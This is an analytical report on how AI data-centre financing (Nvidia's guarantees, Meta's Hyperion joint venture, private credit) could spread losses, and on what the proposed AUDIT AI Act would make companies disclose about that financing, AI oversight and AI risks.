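A hypothetical chipmaker sells a start-up $8 billion of chips a year at a 75% gross margin. The chipmaker owns $5 billion of the start-up's shares and has guaranteed that the start-up's rented data centre will be worth $12 billion. The table shows what happens if the start-up goes bankrupt in a strong market, where a new tenant takes the building and buys the same chips, and in a slump, where the building sells for only $5 billion.

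| Chipmaker's loss | Strong market | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| One year's gross profit on chip sales | Nothing | $6 billion |
| Shares in the start-up | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Payment under the guarantee | Nothing | $7 billion |
| Total | $5 billion | $18 billion |

In the slump, the chipmaker loses three times as much as it would from lost sales alone. Other customers would probably be in trouble at the same time, so it could face several such losses at once. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" through its chip sales and its shareholdings. The guarantees add to that exposure.

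If Nvidia's customers bought fewer chips, the company might also have to pay for components and factory capacity that it no longer needed. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

At its present level of profit, Nvidia could cover a full payment of $118 billion on its guarantees with six months of earnings. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter and $59.7 billion for the one before. But a slump bad enough to trigger the Ohio guarantee would probably have cut Nvidia's profits already.

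### Testing Warner's claim

Mark Warner, the bill's lead sponsor, told Politico that poor transparency makes it hard to judge how widely a setback in AI investment could spread through the economy. IANS points out that this is his assessment of a potential risk, not a finding that a collapse is near. He is right only if losses could spread well beyond the technology companies and outsiders cannot tell where they would fall.

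The Fed's November 2026 report describes several ways losses could spread. If a data centre's tenant stops paying and nobody replaces it, the developer may be unable to repay its lenders. The holders of the riskiest debt normally lose money first. According to Lichtenberg, they include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which are investment funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses. Other private credit funds, which lend outside the public bond market, also hold some of it.

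Bond funds and life insurers would respond to losses differently. Investors can usually withdraw from a bond fund at short notice, and to pay them the fund may have to sell bonds unrelated to AI, which pushes down the prices of those bonds too. Life insurers can more easily wait for prices to recover because they owe most of their money years from now, but they may need more capital if rating agencies downgrade their holdings.

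Banks could lose money on the loans they make directly and on their loans to the private credit funds. The Fed found that the largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, AI-related SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities. A loan to Microsoft or an electricity company is much safer than one to a developer with a single tenant, and only part of the exposure would be at risk if AI disappointed investors. A 5% loss on all of it would be about $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, earned in 2024. Banks could absorb that if it were spread among them, but it might be concentrated in a few.

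AI borrowing has also become a much larger part of the bond market. Companies linked to advanced computing had issued more than $680 billion of debt by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Their share of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. A fund that tracks the bond market therefore now lends a good deal to AI, whether or not its investors intended that. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 financial professionals, 87% named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. The survey is good evidence of worry, but with so few respondents it gives little indication of how likely a crisis is.

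The Bank of England had described similar connections in its Financial Stability Report of December 2025. It expected debt to fund much of the future AI infrastructure and warned that, as AI companies borrowed more and became more closely linked, a fall in share prices could also lead to losses on loans.

The evidence supports Warner on transparency more strongly for lenders than for technology companies. The Fed could add up $3 trillion of commitments because technology companies report them, and Nvidia announced the total of its own guarantees. The Fed also estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt linked to advanced computing is outstanding, but says private credit makes the full amount harder to measure. The same loss can also appear in several places. If a bank lends to a private credit fund that lends to an SPV, adding all three exposures together counts some of the money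 more than once.

Michael Barr, the Fed governor, argues that this opacity could itself worsen a sell-off, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who cannot tell which funds hold bad loans may withdraw from all of them. This is plausible, and something similar happened in 2007 and 2008, when banks became reluctant to lend to each other because they did not know who held the worst mortgage debt. The precedent does not show that AI losses would be large enough to cause a similar panic. Fed staff have only recently begun to model AI scenarios, including one in which the technology disappoints.

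### What Nvidia's fall in value shows

Losses can spread faster through share prices than through loans. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth more than $5 trillion. Osmonbekov reports that its value had fallen to $3.7 trillion by 18 November 2026, the day after it announced that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. Shareholders had lost at least $1.3 trillion from the peak.

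Investors had reasons to sell that were specific to Nvidia, including Huang's resignation on 12 November, less than a week before the results. The decline also took place over an unknown part of the preceding year, and the two market values do not show how much of it happened in November or how far other AI companies fell with it.

A fall in share prices becomes contagion when it forces others to take losses or sell assets. This can happen if investors have borrowed against their shares, or if AI companies can no longer raise money by selling new ones. Nvidia's figures show little sign of this so far. Its shareholdings in other companies produced a net gain of $1.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, despite a $1 billion loss on stakes in unlisted companies. That quarter ended before Huang resigned, and the Fed's report uses data only up to 28 October, so neither could reflect his departure.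 Rising interest rates on AI debt, or developers failing to refinance their loans, would be much better evidence that trouble was spreading.

### The case for supplier finance

Suppliers have long financed their customers. General Motors set up a lending arm in 1919 so that dealers and drivers could buy its cars, and makers of aircraft and farm machinery do much the same. A manufacturer often understands its product's resale value better than a bank does, and may know more about how its customers are doing. Kress says Nvidia looks closely at a customer's plans and financial strength before it helps pay for a data centre.

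Most of Nvidia's sales also go to companies that can fund their own purchases. In its latest quarter, $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Revenue from this second group grew by 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 70% for hyperscalers. Many customers in the faster-growing group do not need Nvidia's help, but the group includes the neoclouds, which depend far more on outside finance.

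Even the largest buyers have less spare cash than they did. 董 reports that Alphabet and Amazon have recently had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. They can borrow easily and could recover much of the cash by building less, but signed leases and purchase contracts limit how quickly they could cut back.

Supporters of the deals also point out that customers are using the computing power. Hardware is scarce, and John Lloyd, a credit manager at Janus Henderson, argues that growth in the use of AI would have to collapse before guarantors had to pay. He thinks the companies are trying to finance their obligations, not hide them. But use can grow while income falls, so a full data centre could still earn too little to cover its rent. 董 also reports that prices for some tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge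 for, had dropped by more than half within weeks in the summer of 2026, as cheap Chinese models competed for customers.

Critics often compare today's deals with those of telecom equipment makers around 2000. Lucent, then one of the largest, had promised customers about $8 billion of loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Many of these customers were new telephone and internet companies that had borrowed heavily to build networks before they had enough subscribers. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost the money Winstar owed it and any future orders from the company. Its sales collapsed as other carriers failed or stopped building.

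Nvidia's guarantees are also about 25% of its annual sales, if its latest quarter is typical. But Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was and could pay the guarantees from half a year's earnings, whereas Lucent's promises exceeded its profit in its best year. Nvidia's customers are also using their equipment heavily, while much of the fibre-optic cable from the telecom boom lay idle at first. That cable remained useful for decades, and later owners bought it cheaply. AI chips last only a few years, so lenders who repossessed them in a slump could not wait nearly as long for demand to return.

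## What companies would have to reveal about their AI financing

The financing provision of the AUDIT AI Act would require non-financial public companies to identify their AI infrastructure entities and financing arrangements in annual reports, quarterly reports and offering documents. The SEC would decide how much detail they had to give about each one.

### Required names and optional details

Faisal lists joint ventures, SPVs, VIEs and "other major debt arrangements" among the things companies would have to identify. IANS adds that the arrangements could include leases, guarantees and servicing commitments. The categories overlap, since Hyperion is a joint venture, an SPV and a VIE all at once, but each also covers deals that the others might miss:

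- Joint ventures include businesses that a company owns with a partner, even if they have plenty of equity and little debt.
- SPVs include those that belong entirely to a developer. It is unclear whether a tenant would have to name its landlord's SPV, or only entities that it partly owns.
- VIEs include entities whose losses a company would share through a contract. An ordinary lease at a market rent does not usually expose the tenant in this way, but a residual value guarantee does.
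- Leases include those in which the tenant has no stake in the building and guarantees nothing.
- Guarantees would bring in chipmakers such as Nvidia, which supports buildings that it neither owns nor rents.
- Servicing commitments are the least clear. Lenders use "servicing" for collecting payments on a loan, but here it could also mean running a data centre for its owner, as Meta will do at Hyperion.

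IANS reports that the SEC would decide what companies must disclose beyond identification, "potentially including" ownership stakes, debt levels, major counterparties and contractual commitments. Under the narrowest rule, a company could report only that it has an interest in an entity called Prairie Compute LLC. Under a full rule, it would also report that it owns 20% of Prairie Compute, that the entity owes $8 billion to insurers, and that the company has promised it $3 billion of rent and guaranteed $9 billion of its value. The name alone would be of some use, because people could look it up in land records, building permits and court cases, but investors would need the full disclosure to work out who loses money if the entity's building stands empty.

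The provision may also miss the largest category of commitments. At the end of September 2026, Meta had $355.7 billion of leases that had not begun and $454.5 billion of contracts it could not cancel, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026). Many of those contracts are to buy cloud capacity and energy, so they might not count as leases or debt. IANS mentions "contractual commitments" only among the details that the SEC might require. Meta could therefore have to name its landlords but still report its commitments to most suppliers as a single total.

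### What the law already requires

Congress gave the SEC a similar order after Enron's collapse. Section 401(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to make companies disclose, quarterly and annually, all material off-balance-sheet transactions, obligations and relationships that "may" have a material effect on their finances. This requirement is still law and applies to every industry, including AI.

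The SEC carried it out with a rule in 2003. Companies had to add a separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements to management's discussion, giving each arrangement's business purpose, the amounts involved and the events that could force the company to pay. Most also had to include a table in the annual report showing how much they were due to pay on debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years and later.

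The SEC narrowed Congress's requirement when it wrote the rule. It first proposed that companies disclose an arrangement unless the chance of a material effect was remote. After objections that this would produce too much disclosure, it required disclosure only when a material effect was "reasonably likely". A company would probably have had to disclose a guarantee with a 15% chance of causing a large loss under the proposed test, but it could argue that the final rule didn't require this. The AUDIT AI Act contains undefined words that would give the SEC similar room to narrow its requirements.

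On 19 November 2020, the SEC abolished the separate section and the table. Companies now cover off-balance-sheet obligations wherever they fit in management's discussion, and describe their material cash requirements in any format. The SEC argued that the notes to the accounts already contained most of the old section and much of the table. Some investors had asked it to keep the table because it put the information in one place. A company must still report a material new off-balance-sheet obligation within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for important events.

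The notes now do most of the work. The FASB's standards require the following for material items:

| Subject of the note | What the company must report | What it can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| VIEs it does not consolidate | Its maximum loss, its reasons for not consolidating, and information on the VIEs' size and financing | Separate figures for each VIE, if it groups similar ones together |
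| Leases that have not begun | Information on leases that create significant rights and obligations, including any role in construction | The landlord's name and a schedule of payments |
| Guarantees of other companies' debts | The most it could have to pay, how long the guarantee lasts and what would trigger it, even if payment is unlikely | The name of the company it is supporting |
| Purchase commitments | Yearly amounts, for long contracts that it cannot cancel and that helped the supplier finance its facilities | Most other orders |

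The rule on purchase commitments dates from 1981, when a customer's promise to pay for pipeline space could help the builder get a loan. A contract that lets a young cloud company borrow for a data centre fits that description well. An order for chips from an established manufacturer usually doesn't, even if it's worth billions of dollars. Many companies report such orders anyway, but they have some freedom over what to include. That freedom was the weakest point in the SEC's case for dropping the table.

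The SEC could bring back the section and the table using the power it has had since 2002. The AUDIT AI Act would require the SEC to act, with a focus on AI, and would require companies to identify entities that they can now leave unnamed or combine.

### Hyperion before and after

Hyperion is among the best-documented AI financing deals, so it is a hard test of whether the bill would add to what companies already disclose. The table starts from Meta's note on the venture in its report for the quarter ending 31 March 2026.

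| Subject | What Meta's note already gives | What the bill would add | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The venture | A 20% stake in a data-centre campus in Louisiana | The venture's name | Nothing important |
| The partner | No name | Blue Owl's name, if the SEC required major counterparties | The investors in Blue Owl's funds |
| Debt | No figure | The amount, if the SEC required debt levels and defined them broadly | Who holds the bonds now |
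| Rent | $12.31 billion for the first four years, starting in 2029 | Probably nothing | Whether Meta expects to renew |
| Guarantee | A threshold of about $28 billion that falls over time | Perhaps the schedule on which it falls | What the campus would sell for |
| Maximum loss | $45.99 billion | Nothing | How likely a large loss is |
| Servers for the campus | No separate figure | Nothing, unless the rule covered purchases | The full cost of putting the campus to work |

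Meta named Blue Owl and PIMCO in its October 2025 press release, so the partner's identity was already public. The amount of debt would be the most useful addition, but the SEC would have to word the requirement carefully to get it. The bonds, which press reports put at more than $27 billion, were sold by Beignet Investor LLC, through which Blue Owl's funds hold their 80% share, and not by the venture itself. If the SEC asked only for the debts of entities in which Meta has a stake, Meta might correctly leave the bonds out. To capture them, the rule would have to include money that the other owners borrow against their shares.

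Meta has already published this kind of figure for another campus, in El Paso, Texas. When it announced the venture with BlackRock, it disclosed that $12.5 billion of debt would fund part of BlackRock's investment. The terms closely resemble Hyperion's. BlackRock takes 80%, the first leases last four years, and Meta guarantees the buildings' value for 16 years. Because Meta disclosed the debt, readers can see that the guarantee's threshold, which starts at about $13 billion, is slightly more than the lenders are owed. For Hyperion, they had to rely on press reports to make the same comparison. A uniform rule would not let the company choose whether to disclose the debt, and the El Paso announcement makes it harder to argue that disclosing it does commercial harm.

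The bill would do less to help readers judge whether Meta is right to keep Hyperion off its balance sheet. *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project and audit firm* (gmt8press, 2026) describes how Meta's auditor, EY, drew attention to that accounting in its report on the 2025 accounts. The article calls this a warning, which is too strong, because American auditors must point out "critical audit matters", which are material items that required especially difficult judgement, and doing so does not imply that the company got them wrong. EY's statement does show investors that Meta's decision was a close enough call to deserve attention, but quarterly reports include no such statement.

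The bill would probably change Meta's disclosures about its other VIEs more than those about Hyperion. Meta had up to $5.79 billion at risk in these other VIEs at the end of March, but it reports only the total and doesn't name them. Under the bill, it would have to identify any that own or finance AI infrastructure.

### Whether the footnotes are enough

The Fed, Nikkei and Cape Fear Advisors all built their estimates from company filings. Opponents of the bill can argue that if outsiders can already count $3 trillion of commitments, a new list may add little but paperwork. This argument is good for totals but much weaker for individual deals.

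Meta discloses its AI financing across several notes in its March report. The Hyperion campus is in the note on stakes in private companies, a plan to hand other data centres to a partner is in the note on property, and the $5 billion that Meta has set aside for a supplier is in the note on financial instruments. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), which mainly deals with lawsuits, includes the $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. It does not mention Hyperion, so it is unclear whether that total includes the campus's $12.31 billion of rent, and a reader who adds the two figures may be counting the rent twice.

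In the same note, Meta gives due dates for only part of its contracts. Of the $237.67 billion it could not cancel in March, $148 billion, or 62%, falls due in unspecified years after 2027. Meta also gives no amount for energy contracts of up to 25 years that set no minimum purchase. The old table would have sorted the firm commitments by date, although companies had to produce it only once a year.

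A yearly table would have missed large changes during 2026. Meta's total for leases that had not begun rose to $278.99 billion by the end of June, as BTW Media (2026) notes, and then to $355.7 billion by the end of September, nearly twice the March figure. In July alone, Meta signed about $68 billion of data-centre leases with terms of 18 to 20 years, compared with four years for Hyperion. The July leases also appear to lack Hyperion's option of leaving early and paying under a guarantee. Investors would want to know how much of the total came from each type of lease, which the total alone does not show.

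Totals are also easy to mislabel. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) describes Meta's $454.52 billion of contracts as "AI commitments", but 金融界 notes that some of the money is for consumer devices. The $825 billion in 金融界's headline includes up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may never have to buy.

Naming the entity that owns a campus would help most when two public companies report obligations tied to the same one. Suppose a cloud company signs $10 billion of leases on a campus and a chipmaker guarantees $10 billion of the campus's value. An analyst who adds up both companies' notes gets $20 billion and may conclude that there are two campuses, because the present totals don't identify the campus behind each amount. If both companies had to name the owner, the analyst could match the entries and see that both depend on the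 same tenants and local demand.

A list of names alone will not make companies comparable, though. The SEC would also have to supply common definitions and figures. The location of the list matters too. Companies tag the numbers in their financial statements and notes so that computers can collect them, and auditors check the annual figures. Management's discussion is generally neither tagged nor audited. If the SEC put the new information there without requiring tags, researchers would still have to gather it by hand.

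Companies may also object that naming their partners would show rivals where they plan to build and lead landowners and power suppliers to raise their prices. This is a fair concern for a site that a company has not yet secured, but it is less convincing once the company has signed a lease and construction has started. The SEC lets companies black out commercially sensitive terms when they file important contracts, and it could allow something similar here.

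### What the Enron-era rules achieved

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required the SEC to study whether off-balance-sheet disclosure was working. SEC staff published the results in June 2005. They examined filings from the 100 largest companies and a random sample of 100 others, and used them to estimate totals for all American public companies.

The staff estimated that companies owed about $1.25 trillion, before discounting, under operating leases that appeared only in the notes. They could measure leases well because accounting standards had long required every company to report its future rent in much the same way. SPVs were much harder to count because companies did not have to label them as SPVs and could describe them in different terms. The staff called for more consistent disclosure and for changes to the accounting for leases and pensions.

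The study came too soon to show how much the new rules had changed. It had no comparable sample from before 2003, and the SEC had applied the rules to everyone at once, leaving no exempt large companies for comparison. It does show that uniform reporting lets outsiders add up obligations even when they stay off the balance sheet. The study also had a lasting effect on accounting. The FASB issued a new lease standard in 2016, and since 2019 large companies have had to record most leases as liabilities once the leases begin. Leases that have not yet begun, such as those Meta has signed for buildings still under construction, remain off the balance sheet.

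The requirement to publish a maximum loss, as Meta does for Hyperion, also dates from that period. The VIE rules introduced it in 2003, and without it readers would have to piece the figure together themselves.

The rules did much less to prepare investors for the financial crisis. In November 2007, Citigroup revealed that it had taken on about $25 billion of mortgage-related debt because it had promised to buy the debt if other investors stopped doing so. Its annual reports had included a section on off-balance-sheet arrangements for years, but few outsiders had understood the size of that promise. Citigroup's managers had thought they were very unlikely to have to buy the debt. A rule that relies on a company's own view of what is likely tends to fail in this way, because the most dangerous promises are often those that nobody expects to have to keep. A tenant or chipmaker that guarantees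 a data centre's value is making a similar promise, although Meta and Nvidia have published the size of theirs.

### Deals the provision could miss

The largest gap is private companies. If a private AI developer rents a campus from a private landlord, and a private credit fund lends the money, investors will see the deal only if a public company, such as a chipmaker that guarantees the campus, has to report its part. The deals that remain undisclosed may be riskier, because no one with strong credit backs them. The exclusion of financial companies widens the gap. Blue Owl Capital is publicly listed, but it would presumably count as financial and so would not have to report its side of Hyperion. The AI Bubble Transparency Act, which the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats promoted in June, would cover some of these deals by collecting data from lenders.

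Any threshold the SEC chose would create another gap. With a threshold of $1 billion per arrangement, a company could sign 20 leases worth $900 million each and leave $18 billion off its list. The usual remedy is to make companies add together deals that share a site, a landlord or a lender. A very low threshold would also work, but it could make the important arrangements hard to find among hundreds of small ones.

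Companies can also change the form of a deal to stay outside a definition. Banks did so soon after the FASB issued the original VIE rules, which used a test based on expected losses. The accounting researchers Daniel Bens and Steven Monahan found that American banks paid to restructure vehicles that issued short-term debt so they would not have to consolidate them. A bank could sell an outside investor a small note that absorbed most of the expected losses, while keeping the risk of a much larger, less likely loss. Lehman Brothers went further in 2008 by treating some short-term borrowing as sales of securities. This removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, and Lehman did not disclose the practice to investors in its filings.

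For AI, the simplest change would be to replace leases with contracts for computing capacity. Under accounting standards, a contract contains a lease only if the customer controls a particular asset, such as a building or an identified set of servers. If the supplier can freely move the customer's work to other machines, the customer is buying a service. The customer may owe the same payments for as many years as under a lease, but it would have no landlord to name, and the provision might not apply.

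Supplier finance could escape disclosure in a similar way. Faisal reports that the provision is meant to expose deals in which suppliers help fund the data centres that buy their products. A chipmaker's guarantee would clearly count, but a chipmaker that buys shares in a customer has not formed a joint venture, set up an SPV or lent any money. Neither account of the bill makes clear whether Nvidia would have to identify the customers whose shares it owns.

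The SEC could close many of these gaps by defining an arrangement by its effect. For example, the definition could cover any contract or investment that would cost a company more than a set amount if an AI data centre lost its tenants. This would be harder to avoid than a list of legal forms, but it would also cover some ordinary electricity contracts and building loans, and companies would have to estimate their losses before knowing whether they had to report anything.

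## What companies would have to say about AI oversight and AI risk

The governance and risk provisions of the AUDIT AI Act would mostly require companies to describe their oversight and risks. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a description of oversight matches what a company does than to look up a named joint venture.

### Policies and board committees

The governance provision follows a "comply or explain" approach, which would let a company go without an AI governance policy or a board committee for AI as long as it said so and gave its reasons.

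The two published accounts differ on what kind of committee would count. Faisal describes one "dedicated exclusively to AI". IANS also uses the word "dedicated", but adds that the bill's text lets a company name an existing committee with broader duties if it already oversees AI. Both accounts could be right if the bill's question refers to a dedicated committee but a company may answer by naming its audit or risk committee. Since IANS attributes this option to the bill's text, an existing committee that oversees AI would very probably count.

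That makes the provision easy to satisfy. Audit committees already discuss AI, and EY (2025) listed updates to AI governance among their current subjects in a quarterly briefing for them. A board that had never assigned AI oversight could add it to the audit committee's charter and report that it had a committee. A stricter rule might not improve oversight, though. A separate AI committee at a company that builds data centres would need to understand leases and debt, which the audit committee already reviews, and splitting the work could leave each committee assuming that the other had checked a deal.

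Faisal also reports that companies with a policy would have to publish it, a duty IANS does not mention. If the final text includes this duty, a company with a frank internal policy might write a shorter, blander one for the public. "AI governance policy" could also mean very different things. One company's policy might bar staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot, while another's might specify who must approve a $10 billion lease. Investors worried about AI financing would want the second kind, but neither account suggests that the bill requires it.

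The legal force of a published policy would depend on its wording. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after breaching the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because the company had promoted that code. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017, holding that such codes are "inherently aspirational". SolarWinds, a software company that hackers used to reach its customers, had made more specific claims on its website about passwords and access controls. In 2024 a judge let the SEC pursue a fraud case over those claims, though the agency dropped it the next year. A company's lawyers would therefore probably prefer "we are committed to responsible AI" to "we test every model before release".

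### What earlier rules changed

Two other sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are the closest American models for the governance provision. Section 406 requires a company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, why not. Section 407 requires the same disclosure about whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert.

The SEC softened section 407 when it wrote the rule. Congress had told it to consider experience as an accountant, an auditor or a senior finance officer. The SEC also accepted people who had supervised such officers, which let in many former chief executives. Almost every large company now names an expert, so few have to explain why they lack one. But these experts have very different skills, and investors seem to care about the difference. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise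 on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, examined share prices when companies appointed 702 outside directors to audit committees, before the rule took effect. Prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise but did not react when the member met only the broader definition.

Section 406 was only briefly a comply-or-explain rule for listed companies. In November 2003 the SEC approved New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules that made a code of ethics compulsory, so nearly every listed company now has one. The SEC had said that codes should vary from company to company. *Commonality in Codes of Ethics* (Forster, Loughran and McDonald, 2009) compared the text of codes from S&P 500 companies, roughly the 500 largest listed in the United States, and from a sample of smaller firms. It found many shared sentences and a few codes that were essentially identical.

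Britain has used comply or explain for much longer, as the basis of its corporate governance code. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK*. Under this approach, more of them complied with the code over time, or at least reported that they did, but those that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative reasons. Companies may also comply when they have good reasons not to. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine, well-explained reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest.

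The SEC's cybersecurity rule of July 2023 is more recent and covers a similar subject. It has two parts:

- A company must report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.
- In each 10-K, it must describe how it manages cybersecurity risk, what role managers play, and how the board oversees the risk, naming any responsible committee.

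This rule does not require companies to explain why something is absent. The SEC had proposed that companies also disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise and how often the board discussed the subject, but it dropped both proposals after companies objected. How often the board discussed cybersecurity would have been one of the few facts in the section that companies could not disclose with a stock phrase.

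At first, some companies, presumably worried about missing the deadline, used the new item to report incidents that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division, Erik Gerding, asked them to report such incidents under a different item, so that investors could tell which incidents were material. It is too early to say whether the annual descriptions have made companies more secure. Companies that disclose more may simply have had better security already, or hackers may attack them more often.

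The evidence from all these rules suggests that the AUDIT AI Act would quickly lead most companies to adopt a policy and name a committee. It gives much less reason to expect boards to supervise AI differently.

### The risk categories

The risk section for companies with significant AI exposure would have fixed categories. IANS lists four, and Faisal adds reliance on foreign models.

A company depends on an outside model if it builds a product on someone else's AI system. Suppose a software company earns an operating profit of $30 million after paying $40 million a year for access to a model. If the supplier raises its price by half and the company cannot pass on the increase, its profit falls by $20 million, or two-thirds. The supplier may also withdraw access or start selling a rival product. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding-tool maker Windsurf, Anthropic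 cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice.

Concentration among computing providers is a separate danger, because a company could use several models that all run in the same cloud. A fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 disrupted thousands of services around the world. A dominant provider can also raise prices, or favour its own products when capacity is scarce. For AI debt, a provider's dependence on a few customers matters more. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Accounting standards already require companies to report when one customer accounts for at least 10% of revenue, but set no such percentage for suppliers.

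The category for changing costs covers both training a model and running it. A company that sells subscriptions at $20 a month makes money if the average customer uses $8 of computing. If customers start giving the service longer tasks and use three times as much computing, each one costs $24 and the company loses $4 a month per customer. Falling model prices help companies that pay to use models, but they can hurt a developer that has signed long leases for the computing capacity to run its own, because it must pay the same rent out of lower revenue.

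Data-rights liabilities arise when a company trains or runs a model on material it had no right to use. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the total could in theory have reached about $75 billion. Accounting standards require a company to disclose a significant loss from a lawsuit once the loss is reasonably possible. A risk section could also cover claims that nobody has brought yet, such as those over a licence that expires next year.

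American companies rely on foreign models too, often Chinese ones that anyone can download. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A foreign developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on the user's own servers, but the user could still have to replace it at short notice if the US government restricted such models or a large customer refused to accept them. Faisal describes this category as covering only "frontier" models, the most capable ones, so a company that uses a small foreign model in an important product might be able to leave it out.

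Both accounts' lists leave out some of the AI risks that companies disclose most often today, such as cyberattacks and damage to their reputation. The bill's categories deal mainly with costs and suppliers. Companies would presumably keep describing the other risks in the ordinary risk section, so a reader interested in all of a company's AI risks would have to read that section as well as the disclosures required by the bill.

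### Who has "significant AI exposure"

Neither account gives a definition, and different tests would cover different companies. A test based on revenue from AI products might miss Meta, which is spending heavily on AI but earns nearly all its money from advertising. A test based on spending would include Meta but might miss a small firm whose only product depends on a single outside model that costs it $3 million a year. If companies judged their own exposure, similar firms could reach different conclusions, and investors would not know whether a company without the section had little exposure or had read the definition narrowly.

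The SEC could combine the tests and require the section if AI accounted for more than a set share of a company's revenue or capital spending, or if losing one AI supplier would seriously disrupt its business. The first test would be easy to check, while the second would rely on the company's judgement but is probably the only one that would cover the small firm.

### What companies disclose now

Large companies have quickly added AI to the risks they disclose. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, counted 380 S&P 500 companies, or 76%, that added or expanded descriptions of AI as a material risk that year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*. At least 100 mentioned bias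 in AI systems' inputs or outputs.

Fewer companies outside this group do so. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with legal and competitive risks the most common. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk, so the increase may partly be due to companies copying each other.

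Fewer companies disclose board oversight of AI, but the number is also rising. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats figures that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had taken from another source. Only 15% of the S&P 500 disclosed board oversight of AI, 40% provided AI-related disclosures, and 60% saw AI as a material risk. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, since companies should disclose material risks in their 10-Ks. The figures may come from different years or kinds of document. The 15% is probably also out of date. In a 2025 review of 80 of the 100 largest American companies by revenue, EY found that 40% had given AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. No federal rule required this change, which weakens the case for the governance provision at the largest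 firms. Small companies face less pressure from big investors and could be slower to follow.

Even studies of the same filings can disagree. The Conference Board found that one in five S&P 500 companies named AI-related cybersecurity as a risk in 2025, while the Autonomy Institute found that two in five did. The researchers had to decide whether a sentence about hackers who use AI described an AI risk or an ordinary cyber risk. With fixed categories, companies would make that decision when they wrote the filing.

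### From a vague warning to a useful one

Meta warned in its 10-K for 2024 that there could be "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services", a statement that any company using AI could make. The surrounding text lists more specific risks, including copyright claims and harmful output, but gives investors little sense of how much money is at stake.

A useful disclosure would first state how much of Meta's computing capacity serves its existing advertising business and how much is for products that do not yet earn money. It would then describe what Meta could do with the latter capacity if those products failed, including which leases it could leave, whether it could rent capacity to other companies, and how much it would still owe. This information could be very important to shareholders because Meta's future leases are so large. Meta could provide it without predicting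 whether its products would succeed.

The same approach works for the bill's categories:

| Risk | What would help investors judge it |
|---|---|
| Outside models | The share of revenue from products that need one supplier's model, and how long a switch would take |
| Computing providers | The share of computing from the largest provider, and whether a second could take over |
| Training and running costs | The effect on profit if the cost of serving customers rose by half |
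| Data rights | Which important data licences expire soon, and what claims the company faces |
| Foreign models | Which products use them, and what replacing them would cost |

Researchers have found such detail useful. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk sections, and that analysts could better assess those companies' risk. It measured specificity as the share of words that named particular people, places, organisations, dates or amounts. Even fairly standard text can carry some information. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2023) found that American companies were more likely to suffer cyberattacks if their cybersecurity warnings resembled those that other companies had published before hackers attacked them.

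Some of the vagueness is a response to the law. Under a 1995 statute, investors generally cannot sue a company over a forecast that turns out wrong if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied it, so lawyers have good reason to add warnings and keep them. Companies also run a risk if they describe something as merely possible after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for warning that privacy failures could harm it without mentioning a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network.

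The SEC has tried to discourage padding. Since 2020, companies have had to summarize risk sections longer than 15 pages in no more than two pages, and to put risks that could apply to any company at the end, under a separate heading. Meta's sentence arguably belongs under that heading.

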